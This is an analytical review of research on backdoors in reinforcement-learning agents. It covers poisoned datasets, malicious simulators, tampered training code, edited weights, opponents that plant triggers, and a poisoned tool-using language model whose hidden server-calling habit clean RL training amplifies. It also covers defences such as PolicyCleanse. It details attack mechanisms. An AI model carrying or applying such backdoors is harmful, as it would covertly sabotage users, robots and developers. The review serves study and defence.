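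Q-Incept, the practical version, trains its own network to estimate the value of each action and uses those estimates to find the steps worth altering. In a later comparison on four Atari games, it succeeded between 99.2% and 100% of the time with the trigger on 0.3% of steps. It picks the best action from a list, so it does not extend easily to robots, whose actions are continuous quantities such as speed and steering angle. The attacker also still needs access to the training machine and the ability to rewrite observations, actions and rewards.

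### Poisoned datasets

Some agents learn offline, from a fixed dataset that others have recorded, because letting an untrained robot or medical system experiment would be expensive or dangerous. Each record holds a situation, an action, a reward and the situation that followed. An attacker who supplies some of the data can change these records but cannot otherwise influence training.

Offline algorithms make this kind of poisoning difficult because they avoid actions that are rare in the dataset. Conservative Q-learning (CQL), for instance, lowers its value estimates for such actions, so a strange action with a high reward may have little effect. *CS-GBA* (Zhao, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) presents an attack that stays close to the data in three ways.

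They first decide which 5% of the records to alter. A surrogate network, trained on the clean data, gives each record the score

| r + γ · max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) |,

where the maximum runs over the actions a′ available next. The score measures how far the record departs from what the network expected, and the records with the highest scores have the most influence on learning. For the trigger, the attacker takes one feature that normally varies together with others, such as a joint angle, and sets it to its 95th percentile while leaving the others alone. Each number remains ordinary, and only the combination is unusual. Finally, the attacker starts from the recorded action and moves it a few small steps towards lower value, so that the new action is harmful but still resembles the data. It gets a high reward. (The text sets this to the maximum, but the printed algorithm uses the 75th percentile.)

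On Walker2d, a simulated two-legged walker, a CQL agent trained on the poisoned data had a return of 3,430 without the trigger and 452 when the trigger appeared on every tenth step. BAFFLE, an earlier attack, altered twice as many records but only reduced the return to 1,336. The attack depended heavily on which records were poisoned. When Zhao and colleagues poisoned a random 5%, the return stayed at 2,972.

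The effect depends heavily on how often the trigger appears. When it appeared on every twentieth step, the return was 3,166, so the walker evidently recovered between triggers. On HalfCheetah, another simulated runner, the new attack and BAFFLE were nearly equal against CQL, at 2,873 and 2,944. Zhao and colleagues measure only returns, which show that the trigger harms performance but not how reliably it produces the intended action.

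### A simulator that never touches the reward

Researchers usually train robots in simulators that others have written. The simulator receives an action and returns the next observation, and the user's own code often computes the reward. In that case, a malicious simulator developer could neither see nor change the rewards, which rules out all the attacks above except those on offline data, where there is no simulator.

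Rathbun, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Beware Untrusted Simulators*, found a way around this, which they call Daze. It relies on random actions being a bad strategy in almost any task worth training for. Now and then the simulator adds the trigger to an observation. If the agent responds with the target action, or something close enough to it, the simulator shows the same scene without the trigger and lets the agent choose again. If the agent does anything else, the simulator ignores its choices for a while and carries out random actions instead. The agent then performs badly, and the user's own reward function punishes it.

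During training, the simulator never carries out the target action when the trigger is present, so the action is always harmless. Once the agent is in use, the action takes effect.

The random spell lasts longer the further the agent's action was from the target action, which helps when actions are continuous. Rathbun and colleagues prove that this attack has the same two properties as SleeperNets, provided that random behaviour is never part of a good policy. An agent that takes the target action whenever the trigger appears never enters a random spell, so the best policy for the original task remains the best on clean observations.

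In tests on three simulated bodies, with the trigger on 1% of steps, Daze succeeded 92.4% to 98.5% of the time. TrojDRL reached 20.3% to 65.5% and SleeperNets at most 7.5%, although both could read and change the rewards. The comparison probably favors Daze, since its designers had to adapt the other two attacks to continuous actions. The trigger was also artificial, an extra number added to the end of each observation. On four Atari games, where the older attacks needed no adaptation, Daze succeeded 97.6% to 99.9% of the time and SleeperNets 100%. Without the trigger, poisoned agents mostly earned returns close to those of unpoisoned agents.

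### Tests on real robots

Rathbun and colleagues then moved two of their agents from the simulator to real robots with depth cameras. A Turtlebot2, a small wheeled robot, had to cross an intersection without hitting another robot. A Fetch robot had to carry a ball to a table. In simulation, the backdoors had succeeded 92.3% and 93.2% of the time. On the real hardware, the Turtlebot2 accelerated when the trigger was in view, hardly turned and crashed. The Fetch robot turned sharply left, crashed and dropped the ball. These runs show that a backdoor can still work after the move from simulation to reality, but the evidence is limited to videos, photographs and speeds from individual runs, with no success rate for the real robots.

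*When Backdoors Meet Partial Observability* (Huang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) does give such rates, for a TurtleBot3 that navigates with a camera and a laser scanner. The trigger was a printed patch on the floor. An attacker can put a patch in front of the camera but can't control the laser readings, which differ every time the robot approaches. A policy trained with one fixed patch may therefore respond to it on some approaches but not others.

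Huang and colleagues' attack, DGBA, trains a generator that produces many varieties of patch, and varies their brightness, contrast and size to imitate real conditions. It poisons the 5% of training steps where the agent's action had the largest advantage, positive or negative. On the real robot, the patch produced the intended behaviour (turning left or right, driving straight on, or stopping) in 83.5% of trials with the common training algorithm PPO and 76.3% with another, TRPO. Without the patch, the robot reached its goal in 89.1% of trials with PPO and 90.7% with TRPO, about two to three percentage points less than with clean policies. TrojDRL, BadRL and SleeperNets succeeded in 12% to 57% of trials. With a single fixed patch instead of the generator, DGBA's success rate under PPO fell to 43.4%.

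Huang and colleagues do not report the number of trials alongside these rates, so it is hard to know how precise the rates are. They describe an attacker who can only add patches to a small part of the training data, but their algorithm requires control of the training program. It uses a separate loss to train the policy directly towards the attacker's chosen speeds, and it trains the generator at the same time. These results are therefore little evidence of what an attacker who only supplies data could do.

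The Daze study describes its robot tests as the first example, as far as its researchers know, of such backdoors causing harmful behaviour on real hardware. This is doubtful, because the TurtleBot3 study by Huang and colleagues seems to have appeared about a month earlier. That study does not claim to be first, and says only that earlier work took place almost entirely in simulation. The two groups probably worked in parallel.

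### Tampered components and edited weights

Besides simulators, developers take finished models and the software libraries used for training from others. Vyas, Caron and colleagues (2025) examined both in *Beyond Training-time Poisoning*.

Their first attack, TrojanentRL, alters the rollout buffer, the part of a training program that stores the agent's recent experience. Developers rarely inspect this code. The altered buffer checks for a white trigger in the corner of the image and changes the stored experience, including rewards, much as TrojDRL does. Retraining from scratch doesn't help, because each new agent learns through the same buffer. Vyas and colleagues stress that the attacker never needs access to the victim's own code. However, the buffer can read and rewrite everything the agent learns from, so the attacker has as much power over the data as in TrojDRL and only gains access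 to it differently.

The second attack, InfrectroRL, needs no training at all. The attacker downloads a finished policy, edits its weights and uploads it again under a similar name. In each layer of the network, the attack turns one neuron into part of a switch. The first of these ignores every pixel outside the trigger and outputs

max(0, Σ wₙsₙ + b),

where the sum runs over the trigger's pixels, sₙ is a pixel's brightness and b is a constant. Suppose that the trigger is three fully white pixels (brightness 1), each with a weight of 10, and that b is −29.9. The full trigger gives 30 − 29.9 = 0.1, and the switch turns on. If one pixel is slightly darker, at 0.98, the sum is 29.8 − 29.9 = −0.1, and the switch stays off. Neurons in the later layers multiply the small signal until it overrides everything else and selects the target action. On ordinary screens the switch is silent, and the policy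 behaves as if it had lost one neuron per layer. The whole procedure takes minutes.

InfrectroRL produced the target action on at least 99.25% of triggered steps in all six Atari games that Vyas and colleagues tested, and kept 85% to 100% of the clean return. It also evaded two defences designed for reinforcement learning agents. The table compares it with TrojanentRL on three of the games.

| Game | TrojanentRL: target action | TrojanentRL: loss of return | InfrectroRL: target action | InfrectroRL: loss of return |
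| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Breakout | 29.9% | 40.8% | 99.9% | 98.7% |
| Q*bert | 31.3% | 70.9% | 100% | 100% |
| Space Invaders | 23.5% | 77.9% | 100% | 73.4% |

In Space Invaders, TrojanentRL did slightly more damage even though it produced the target action less than a quarter as often, so the number of wrong decisions was a poor measure of harm here too.

TrojanentRL's low rates may be partly due to the test itself. When Vyas and colleagues reran TrojDRL, it succeeded only 26.8% to 32.9% of the time on these three games. Kiourti and colleagues had reported 99% to 100% across a set of games that included all three, and in the SleeperNets experiments TrojDRL succeeded 99.8% of the time on Breakout and 98.4% on Q*bert. Vyas and colleagues do not explain the difference.

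### When clean training strengthens a backdoor

In all these cases the attacker interferes with reinforcement learning itself or edits its result. In *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors* (November 2026), Lai, Carlini and colleagues showed that the attacker doesn't always need to do this. They studied language models that can use tools. Developers typically train such a model on example conversations, then apply reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers. The attacker poisons only the example conversations, so that a few show the model sending the user's question to a server the attacker runs and using the reply.

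After this first stage, the model contacted the server in at most 0.2% of its answers, so a developer who tested it would probably notice nothing. The reinforcement learning that followed used clean questions and a reward that had not been tampered with. But the server returned correct answers, so contacting it increased the model's reward.

The training method, GRPO, has the model answer each question several times and reinforces the answers that score above the group's average. Suppose a question is too hard for the model and one answer in four happens to use the server. The rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with an average of 0.25, so the answer that used the server scores 0.75 above the average and the others score 0.25 below it. Each time this happens, the model becomes more likely to call the server again.

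In the main test on Qwen3-8B, an open model, the call rate stayed near zero for about 150 training steps, then rose to almost 100% by step 300. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small commercial model, reached about 98% in one run and 40% to 65% in three others. On new kinds of questions, the rates were about 20% for Qwen and 13% for Haiku.

Lai and colleagues support their explanation by noting that calls to the server began to earn a higher advantage around step 80, well before they became common. This timing is puzzling because they also report a call rate of exactly 0% for the first 144 steps, which would leave no calls to score at step 80. In another run, which offers clearer evidence, Qwen's accuracy rose from 44% to 97% as its call rate rose from 2% to 97%, so most of the apparent improvement came from the attacker's answers.

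These models contacted the server whatever the question, so the behaviour had no trigger. In a second set of tests, the poisoned examples included a call to the server only when the question contained a certain instruction about multiple-choice answers. Reinforcement learning then raised the call rate on new questions with this trigger from about 1% to 30% for Qwen and from near zero to 73% for Haiku. Without the trigger, Qwen never called the server, while Haiku called it about 7% of the time. This version needed far fewer poisoned examples, about 30 for Qwen and nine for Haiku.

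The server's replies can also change how the model behaves when it doesn't call the server. Lai and colleagues had the server add a recommendation for one brand of 3D printer, which Qwen copied into its rewarded answers. Qwen's mentions of that brand on separate questions about printers then rose from 7% to 68%. When the server added insecure code instead, the share of insecure answers rose from 6% to 72%, while it stayed at 2% for a model trained without the poisoned examples. Haiku refused to copy the brand recommendation but still sent questions to the server.

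The attack works only if the training environment allows internet connections and the server outperforms the model. In these experiments, the server held the correct answer to every question used in training and testing, which is possible only if the developer trains on public questions. The planted habit must also start out strong enough for reinforcement learning to amplify it. When Lai and colleagues used a smaller share of poisoned examples, 600 steps of the same reinforcement learning failed to do so.

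## How can an opponent's behaviour set off a backdoor?

In a two-player game, the opponent's movements can serve as the trigger. Most of the attacks on agents described so far write the trigger straight into the observation, for instance as a patch of pixels, but an attacker who plays against the agent usually can't do this. A simulated wrestler, for example, observes its own joints and the positions of its opponent's joints. The game software computes these numbers, but whoever controls the opponent can change them by choosing how its joints move.

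The same limits apply outside games. In *Adversarial Policies* (2019), Gleave, Dennis and colleagues give two examples. A driver can change the images another car's camera records but can't make a building disappear. A trader can place orders that appear in a rival's market data but can't alter anyone else's orders.

Researchers describe such contests as two-player Markov games. At each step the players choose actions a₁ and a₂, the game moves from state s to a new state drawn from T(s, a₁, a₂), and each player receives a reward of its own. The attacker, as player 2, can influence what the victim sees only through a₂. If one player's policy π₂ is fixed, the game turns into an ordinary one-player problem with the transitions

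T₁(s, a₁) = T(s, a₁, a₂), where a₂ is drawn from π₂(s).

The fixed player becomes part of the environment, and any standard training method can then find a good reply to it.

### An agent trained to lose

Kiourti and colleagues had suggested using an opponent's moves as a trigger. In *BACKDOORL*, Wang, Javed and colleagues (2021) built an attack around the idea and present it as the first backdoor in competitive reinforcement learning. Their attacker can train the model in any way they like, then supplies it to a user who outsourced the training or downloaded the finished agent. The user can read the program that runs the agent but can't tell what its weights do.

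The victim has to keep playing badly after it sees the trigger in order to lose the match. The attacker also wants a short trigger, since a long one is easier to notice. The victim must therefore remember the trigger for long enough after it ends to lose the match.

The attack starts by training a separate agent to lose quickly. This agent plays against a fixed opponent and learns to maximise

Σ γᵗ (c − R₁),

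where R₁ is the normal reward at step t, which guides an agent towards winning, and c is a negative constant. The minus sign turns the aim around, and c makes every extra step cost something. Suppose that a defeat normally costs 100 points, all other rewards are zero and c is −1. Ignoring the discount, a defeat after 50 steps is worth 100 − 50 = 50, and a defeat after 90 steps is worth only 10.

An agent that does nothing would also lose, but more slowly. In a race between two four-legged robots, a motionless robot blocks its opponent's path, so the opponent has to walk around it. The trained loser lost after 223 steps on average, compared with 266 for the motionless robot. In a race between two humanoid robots, the averages were 54 and 110 steps.

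Next, the attacker writes a script that plays a normal winning policy until the trigger appears and the losing policy afterwards. The script would do the job by itself, but a user who looked at the program would see the switch. Wang and colleagues therefore have the scripted victim play many games and train a single neural network to imitate it, by minimising

Σ ℓ( π(s), a )

over all the recorded steps, where a is the script's action in state s and ℓ measures how far the network's action π(s) is from it. In some of the games the opponent performs the trigger and then returns to normal play. The script is told when this happens, but the recorded states leave that information out, so the network has to learn to recognise the trigger from the opponent's movements.

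The network is an LSTM, which carries memory from one step to the next. Suppose the opponent triggers the backdoor by standing still for ten steps, then plays on as usual. By step 30 its posture looks normal, so a network that received only the current state would respond the same way whether or not the trigger had occurred. An LSTM can respond differently, but its memory fades and lasts a few hundred steps at most, so the victim needs to lose quickly.

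### Four simulated games

Wang and colleagues tested the attack in four games between simulated robots. Two are versions of Run to Goal, one for four-legged "ants" and one for humanoids, in which each robot tries to reach its own finish line first. In You Shall Not Pass, a humanoid runner tries to get past a blocker. In Sumo, a humanoid wins if it has touched its opponent and is still standing after the opponent falls. The trigger was the opponent standing still, which the researchers chose as a compromise between movements that look odd and movements that normal opponents often make. The opponent did this at the start of the game, except in Sumo, where it did so about 60 steps in because a game without contact counts as a tie.

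The table shows the victim's results without the trigger and then with it.

| Game | Wins | Ties | Losses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Run to Goal (Ants) | 49.9% → 23.8% | 5.1% → 2.4% | 45.0% → 73.8% |
| Run to Goal (Humans) | 47.1% → 9.9% | 0.7% → 69.3% | 52.2% → 20.8% |
| You Shall Not Pass | 49.9% → 17.0% | 0% → 0% | 50.1% → 83.0% |
| Sumo (Humans) | 28.1% → 10.9% | 42.2% → 54.7% | 29.7% → 34.4% |

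The victim's wins fell by 17 to 37 percentage points. The paper also states that the victim's losses rose by 4% to 33%, but this is true of only three games. In Run to Goal (Humans), losses fell from 52.2% to 20.8%, so an attacker who wanted to win would have done better without triggering the backdoor. The drop is unlikely to be a misprint, because ties in that game were even more common, at 85% to 95%, when the researchers varied the length of the trigger.

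A tie in a race presumably means that neither robot reached its finish line, so the attacker's robot failed as well. The trigger may have caused this, because a humanoid that stops controlling its joints can fall over. Ties did not increase among the ants, which have four legs and are more stable. The fallen victim may also have blocked the attacker's robot. In both cases, the backdoor is more reliable at stopping the victim from winning than at letting the attacker win.

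Without the trigger, the backdoored agents won about as often as normal agents playing each other in three of the games. In Sumo they won 28.1% of the time and the normal agents 35.5%, so the backdoor made them noticeably worse at that game.

Longer triggers generally worked better. The paper says that they raise "the win rate", which must mean the attacker's. Among the ants, the victim won 40.9% of games after a trigger of five steps, 31.7% after ten and 5.0% after 100. In You Shall Not Pass, its wins fell from 27.8% after five steps to none after 30. In Sumo, the shortest trigger mostly led to ties rather than losses. After five steps the victim won 15.9% of matches, lost 2.8% and tied the rest. After 100 steps it lost 36.8%.

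The attack also needed far more poisoned data than TrojDRL. In the ants' race, the victim still won 44.2% of triggered games when the poisoning rate was 10%, and 26.0% when it was 40%. A high rate matters less to an attacker who trains the model privately, since nobody else sees the data, but an attacker who can only add a few recordings to another person's dataset would not be able to use this method.

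A user might try to remove the backdoor by training the agent further on normal games. Wang and colleagues did this with 1,000 games per agent and then showed the agents the trigger again. Win rates rose from 23.8% to 39.0% in the ants' race, from 17.0% to 23.8% in You Shall Not Pass and from 10.9% to 22.5% in Sumo. The extra training restored more than half of the lost wins in the ants' race and Sumo, but only about a fifth in You Shall Not Pass. In the humanoids' race, the win rate fell further, from 9.9% to 5.0%. More than twice as much extra training changed the results by at most about one percentage point. The researchers explain this by noting that normal games hardly ever contain the trigger, so training on them doesn't make the network forget what it learned about the trigger.

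### Would a normal agent have lost too?

These results leave out one comparison. Wang and colleagues measured the backdoored agent with and without the trigger, and two normal agents playing each other, but they report no test of a normal agent against an opponent that performs the trigger. As Zhang and colleagues found with graphs, a trigger alone can change a clean model's behaviour. Some of the lost wins might therefore reflect an ordinary agent's confusion at an opponent that suddenly stops moving. (The gap persists in later work. Chen, Chin and colleagues (2026), in *Plan2Cleanse*, test a defence on backdoors modelled on BackdooRL, and their "normal" baseline is the backdoored agent without its trigger.)

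The worry is serious because odd behaviour can defeat even agents that have no backdoor. Gleave and colleagues took published agents that others had trained for hundreds of millions of steps against earlier versions of their opponents. They froze each agent and trained a new opponent against it, rewarding the opponent only for winning. This attacker can play against the agent as often as they like but can't see its weights or influence its training. Training the new opponent took 20 million steps, less than 3% of the number used to train the original agents.

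In You Shall Not Pass, the resulting blocker won 86% of games, compared with 47% for a normal blocker. It won without ever standing up. It fell to the ground in a contorted position, and the runner fell over too, even though it could have run past.

To test whether the runner was reacting to what it saw, the researchers gave it a fixed reading in place of the blocker's real position. This blinded runner won 99% of its games against the strange blocker, so it had been vulnerable because it could see its opponent. Against a normal blocker, it did worse than before, losing 78% of its games.

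The method worked less well when the attacker had less freedom. In Sumo, a wrestler that falls over loses, so the new opponent learned to kneel in the middle of the ring. One victim fell over in 88% of its attempts to tackle this opponent, but two others did better and lost to it less often than to normal opponents. The attack had much less success in a version of Sumo with four-legged robots, whose positions take up 15 numbers in the victim's observation instead of 24.

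An attacker who can practise against the victim may therefore not need a backdoor. But a backdoor lets the attacker choose the trigger in advance, keep it short and play normally for the rest of the game. The two kinds of attack also respond differently to further training. When Gleave and colleagues trained the runner against the strange blocker, that blocker's wins fell from 87% to about 10%. But a new blocker trained against the improved runner won at least as often as the first had, by lying on the ground and tripping the runner up.

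Evidence from Gleave and colleagues suggests that the agents in BackdooRL lost because of the backdoor, not because the trigger was odd. They tested opponents that did nothing, and these won less than 1% of games in You Shall Not Pass and Sumo. The answer depends on the game, though, because in a penalty shoot-out these opponents and ones that moved at random won 30% to 50%. An opponent that does nothing for a whole game also differs slightly from one that pauses and then fights.

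The other evidence comes from BackdooRL's own tests of the poisoning rate. In the ants' race, the victim's wins fell steadily as the poisoning rate increased. The rate would have made little difference if the trigger alone had caused the damage. A straight line through the four measurements gives a win rate of about 51% at a poisoning rate of zero, which is also how often normal agents won, so the trigger by itself was probably harmless in that game. There are no such measurements for the other three games.

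### A training partner with a hidden purpose

BackdooRL assumes that the victim's owner accepts a finished agent from the attacker. An owner who trains their own agent would avoid that risk, but the agent still needs an opponent to play against, and the owner may download one. Liu, Cullen and colleagues (2026), in *Fox in the Henhouse*, show that this opponent can plant a backdoor just by playing, without the attacker ever seeing or changing the victim's rewards, observations or weights.

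The opponent has three parts: a policy that plays to win, a policy that plays to lose, and a detector that infers the victim's last action from what has changed on the screen. It plays to win most of the time but, with a probability that the attacker sets, it performs the trigger, which in most tests means taking no action for four steps. If it then detects that the victim has responded with the sequence of actions the attacker wants, such as also doing nothing for four steps, it plays to lose for a while. Otherwise, it goes back to playing to win.

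The victim learns the backdoor from its own reward function. Suppose that the victim loses half a point on average by pausing for four steps, and that the opponent gives away three points when the victim pauses after a trigger. The victim then gains 2.5 points by pausing after a trigger and loses half a point by pausing at any other time. A learning algorithm that estimates future rewards correctly will learn this difference. This opponent rewards the right response, unlike the Daze simulator, which punished wrong ones.

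The losing policy must reliably give away points to a player it has never faced. Liu and colleagues train it against players that try to score as little as possible, so that it learns to lose even to them. The policy avoids the ball in the Atari game Pong, moves its head into the other player's fist in Boxing, and steers into the nearest wall in Surround, where players must avoid walls.

After training, any opponent who knows the trigger can use it. The researchers also trained a small network to decide when to do so. This network receives the opponent's reward minus a penalty for each use of the trigger, so it learns to save the trigger for moments when a lapse by the victim will put it at a serious disadvantage.

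The table shows results for victims trained with PPO while the attacker performed the trigger with a probability of 3%. "Success" is the share of triggers, started at random moments, that produced the attacker's sequence of actions. The other columns show the victim's average score when the opponent spent none, 10% or 30% of its steps on the trigger. The CNN receives the last ten frames of the game, and the LSTM also has a memory of earlier ones.

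| Game and network | Success | Score, no trigger | Score, 10% | Score, 30% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pong, CNN | 34.4% | 15.3 | 12.5 | 9.4 |
| Pong, LSTM | 48.0% | 14.1 | 7.5 | 3.7 |
| Boxing, CNN | 35.0% | 87.6 | 69.4 | 57.1 |
| Boxing, LSTM | 91.3% | 82.6 | 67.9 | 13.1 |
| Surround, CNN | 67.3% | 8.9 | 7.8 | 5.0 |
| Surround, LSTM | 83.2% | 9.0 | 4.5 | 0.7 |

Memory again makes the victim more vulnerable, because the victim has to connect its response with points that arrive some time later, and an LSTM is better at this. The results were similar with DQN, a different training algorithm.

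Liu and colleagues also tested how the trigger affects a clean agent, a comparison missing from BackdooRL. A clean Pong agent scored 18.9 against an opponent that never used the trigger and 19.4 against one that spent 30% of its steps on it, presumably because an opponent that keeps pausing is easier to beat. The drop from 15.3 to 9.4 in the backdoored agent with the same type of network is therefore due to the backdoor.

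The same test shows that the backdoor lowers the agent's score even when the trigger is absent. The poisoned Pong agent scored 15.3 and the clean one 18.9, and at a training probability of 5% the poisoned agent's score fell to 12.2. In Simple Push, a game with continuous actions, the backdoored agent scored −42.7 without the trigger, compared with −24.4 for a clean agent. An owner who knew what a good agent should score might become suspicious.

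The researchers argue that an owner would see nothing unusual during training, but their detailed comparison of training statistics used a probability of only 1%, at which the Pong backdoor worked about a third of the time. Even then, one statistic clearly differed, as training games of Surround averaged 1,837 steps with the attacker and 1,241 without. The owner would need a clean run to notice this, and would not have one if the attacker's opponent were the only one available to train against.

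Having a network learn the best moments to use the trigger during training backfired. Success rates were above 80% in training but fell to between 12% and 26% in later play. The network had learned to use the trigger when the victim was willing to pause anyway, so the victim never learned to pause when pausing would hurt it.

Simple patterns were easier to plant. In Pong, the victim learned to respond to three pauses with three pauses 65.3% of the time, but with a pause, a move up and a move down only 22.2% of the time. These rates seem unstable, though. Two of the study's tables give different success rates, 67.3% and 39.7%, for three pauses answered by three moves down, apparently under the same conditions.

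In Boxing, Liu and colleagues compared their attack with BackdooRL, limiting poison to 3% for both. Their attack had a success rate of 91.3%, against 93.6% for BackdooRL, so the attacker lost little by giving up control of the victim's training. BackdooRL did much better here than its results with 10% poison in the ants' race would suggest, probably because pausing for four steps is far easier to learn than a whole losing strategy.

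Further training on normal games helped only slightly in this study too. After 128,000 extra steps, the attack's success rate in Surround had fallen from 83.2% to 69.5%. The agent scored 9.4 against normal opponents but 3.1 against one that used 30% of its steps to perform the trigger.

The opponent has to keep track of its score and switch between several behaviours, which an ordinary neural network doesn't do, so the attacker has to deliver it as a program. A buyer who reads the program could find the switches. BackdooRL hid a similar script by training a network to imitate it, but Liu and colleagues leave concealing theirs to future work.

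### A crash caused by the car in front

Drivers observe each other's behaviour, as players in a game do, although traffic has no winner. In *Stop-and-Go*, Wang, Sarkar and colleagues (2020) attacked a self-driving car whose task was to prevent traffic jams. Their simulation has 21 vehicles on a circular track 230 metres long. When people drive all of them, small differences in speed grow into waves of stopping and starting. A single car trained by reinforcement learning can smooth out these waves by controlling its own speed. It observes its own speed and position and those of the car in front.

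In the "insurance attack", the driver in front wants the self-driving car to run into them, because in many countries the driver behind is always at fault. The backdoor is triggered when the self-driving car's speed is close to 4.0 metres per second, the car in front is doing about 2.0, and the gap between them is about 2.4 metres. The driver in front creates these conditions by slowing down, and the backdoored car then accelerates.

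In one run the speeds were 3.99 and 2.23 metres per second and the gap was 2.17 metres. The backdoored car accelerated at 0.78 metres per second squared, so the distance it gained on the car in front after t seconds was

1.76t + 0.39t².

The gap shrinks by 2.17 metres after about one second, when the crash occurred. A clean controller in the same situation braked at 2.98 metres per second squared. If it kept braking at that rate while the car in front held its speed, the gap would shrink by only about half a metre. The attack caused a crash in all 20 runs with different starting conditions.

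This trigger needs no memory. Once the car starts to accelerate, the gap only shrinks, so the conditions for accelerating hold until the crash.

In a second attack, the backdoored self-driving car brought back the traffic jams it was supposed to prevent. When the driver in front slowed slightly, to 3.64 metres per second, the backdoored car, 13.45 metres behind, braked sharply and sped up again a few seconds later. A clean controller would have accelerated gently. Stop-and-go waves returned about 25 seconds after the trigger.

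The attacker in this study supplies the controller, as in BackdooRL, and retrains it on 80,000 normal examples and 800 with the trigger. When nobody used the trigger, the backdoored controller's average total reward was 468.2, compared with 469.2 for a clean controller.

The triggers also had to look like normal traffic. Wang and colleagues measured this with the Mahalanobis distance,

d = √( (x − m)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − m) ),

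where x holds the trigger's speeds and gap, m their averages in normal data, and Σ describes how much they vary and how they vary together. A high speed with a small gap can count as unusual even if neither is unusual alone. The crash trigger had a distance of 8.8 and the traffic-jam trigger 15.5, while 99% of the normal data lay within 27.0.

When a trigger is made of ordinary traffic conditions, an innocent driver might set it off by braking at the wrong moment. The study reports three comparison runs in which nobody tried to use the trigger and the controller behaved normally, but three runs on a circular track can't establish how often drivers would set it off by accident on a real road.

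### Triggers spread over time, and a traitor in the team

An opponent is less likely to produce a particular sequence of moves by accident than a single combination of speeds. Chen and colleagues note that sequence triggers are also harder for a defender to search for, since no single observation reveals them.

In *BLAST*, Fang, Yan and colleagues (2025) attacked teams of cooperating agents in the video game StarCraft by planting a backdoor in just one agent. The attacker plays on the enemy side and activates the backdoor by moving a unit near that agent in a fixed sequence of four or five moves. In one trigger, the unit steps towards the agent, back and towards it again, so that the horizontal distance between them alternates between about 0.99 and 0.69 in the game's units. Each position is unremarkable on its own, but the agent detects the sequence because its network has a memory.

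For the next 20 or 40 steps the agent works against its own team. Simply making it play badly might not be enough, because the other agents could make up for it. During training, the researchers therefore replace the agent's reward in this period with

r = ½ r_FS + ½ r_AD.

The first term, r_FS, increases as the teammates' next observations get closer to a "failure" observation, the one recorded when the reward was lowest. The second, r_AD, is the number of teammates the agent has misled. To measure this, the researchers let the agent act normally and note what its teammates do next. They rewind the simulator, have the agent take its new action instead, and count how many teammates act differently. They then rescale both terms to match the game's normal rewards.

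The agent learned to leave the battle while staying in its teammates' sight. Some teammates moved to worse positions, the team stopped concentrating its fire on one enemy at a time, and the enemy killed them all. The table shows the team's win rate under two of the study's three training methods. The maps have teams of eight, three and five agents. Poisoned games made up 5% of training games on the first two maps and 2% on the third.

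| Map and training method | Clean team | Backdoor, no trigger | Backdoor, trigger |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8m, VDN | 95.6% | 93.7% | 3.1% |
| 8m, MAPPO | 97.5% | 91.6% | 18.4% |
| 3m, VDN | 97.4% | 95.5% | 0% |
| 3m, MAPPO | 97.5% | 94.1% | 13.2% |
| 2s3z, VDN | 95.1% | 93.6% | 4.3% |
| 2s3z, MAPPO | 97.9% | 90.8% | 16.7% |

These figures compare the triggered team with a clean team that never met the trigger. As in BackdooRL, there is no test of a clean team against the trigger. This matters less here, because a few steps by one enemy unit are unlikely on their own to cut a team's win rate from 95% to 3%. It is less clear how much of the damage comes from one agent misleading the others. A team of three loses a third of its strength with one fighter, whatever the other two do. The result for the team of eight is stronger evidence that the others were misled, since seven agents would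 normally remain to fight.

To train such an agent, the attacker needs copies of the teammates' policies, which stay frozen during training, and a simulator that they can rewind. Fang and colleagues imagine the attacker as either a contractor who trains the whole team or a participant who brings their own agent to a shared system.

A teammate can also plant a backdoor in someone else's agent. Liu and colleagues adapted their attack to a four-player version of Pong, with the attacker and victim on the same side. Because teammates share results, the attacker can't reward the victim by losing, and instead punishes it by playing badly whenever it ignores the trigger. With a 3% chance of triggering during training, the backdoor worked 41.7% of the time. When the attacker spent 30% of its steps on the trigger, the victim's score fell from 10.0 to 3.3, while a clean agent's fell from 12.1 to 10.4.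 The researchers concede that sabotage is easier to notice in a teammate than in an opponent, but argue that an owner may mistake it for ordinary clumsiness because agents never cooperate perfectly.

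## Can a backdoored agent be detected or made safe?

Further training on normal games removed only part of the BackdooRL backdoor, so someone who downloads an agent needs another way to check or repair it. Many defences for image classifiers depend on properties that a backdoored agent may not have. Neural Cleanse, for example, works only if the backdoor has a target class, but an agent that BackdooRL has trained to lose has no single target action, because losing a match takes many different actions.

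The trigger can also be much larger than a patch. In *PolicyCleanse*, Guo, Li and colleagues (2022) worked with triggers of 25 opponent moves. A simulated humanoid sets 17 numbers at each step, so such a trigger consists of 425 numbers, and the defender doesn't know its length in advance. The harm also takes time to appear, so Guo and colleagues needed about 40 steps of rewards to reliably distinguish the losing behaviour from normal play.

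Defences designed for images can work on agents. STRIP blends an input with other images and checks whether the model's answer stays suspiciously constant. *BehaviorGuard* (Yu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) tested it on a backdoored agent playing Breakout. With the trigger patch on the screen, STRIP raised the agent's score from 33 to 445, the same score it got without the patch. But STRIP works only on triggers added to the observation, so it can't help when the trigger is an opponent's movements.

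### Searching for the trigger

PolicyCleanse trains an opponent to make the suspect agent fail, while the agent itself stays frozen. The defender needs a simulator that returns the agent's rewards, but doesn't need the agent's weights or any clean data. The opponent acts for 10 steps against a humanoid or 40 against a four-legged ant, and earns the negative of the agent's reward. It then stands still for 50 steps while the defender adds up the agent's rewards. If the total is low enough, the opponent gains 1,000 points, and otherwise it loses 1,000. A standard training algorithm improves the opponent, and the cycle repeats.

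For humanoids, "badly enough" means falling over. For ants, the defender first runs the agent 500 times against a motionless opponent and records R, the negative of its total reward. The threshold is

T = median(R) + 4 × 1.4826 × median( |R − median(R)| ).

If the median is 20 and the typical distance from it is 5, T is about 50.

An opponent trained this way might find an ordinary weakness, as the strange opponents of Gleave and colleagues did. But those opponents could act for the whole game, while this one can act for at most 40 steps and must then stand still. Guo and colleagues tested 50 backdoored and 50 clean agents in each game and found no trigger in any clean agent, so a short burst of odd movements was not enough to make a clean agent fail in these games. This partly fills a gap in the BackdooRL experiments, which never showed odd movements to a clean agent.

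A trigger may work only from some starting positions, so the defender repeats the search from several. Within 2,000 rounds of training, the search succeeded from at least 11.6% of starts for ants and 36.6% for humanoids, and by combining starts Guo and colleagues identified every backdoored agent. At 11.6% per start, three independent starts would find a trigger only 31% of the time, so their report that three starts are enough can't hold for the hardest agents. A full search took about six hours on one graphics card, but the first trigger usually appeared within two and a half hours.

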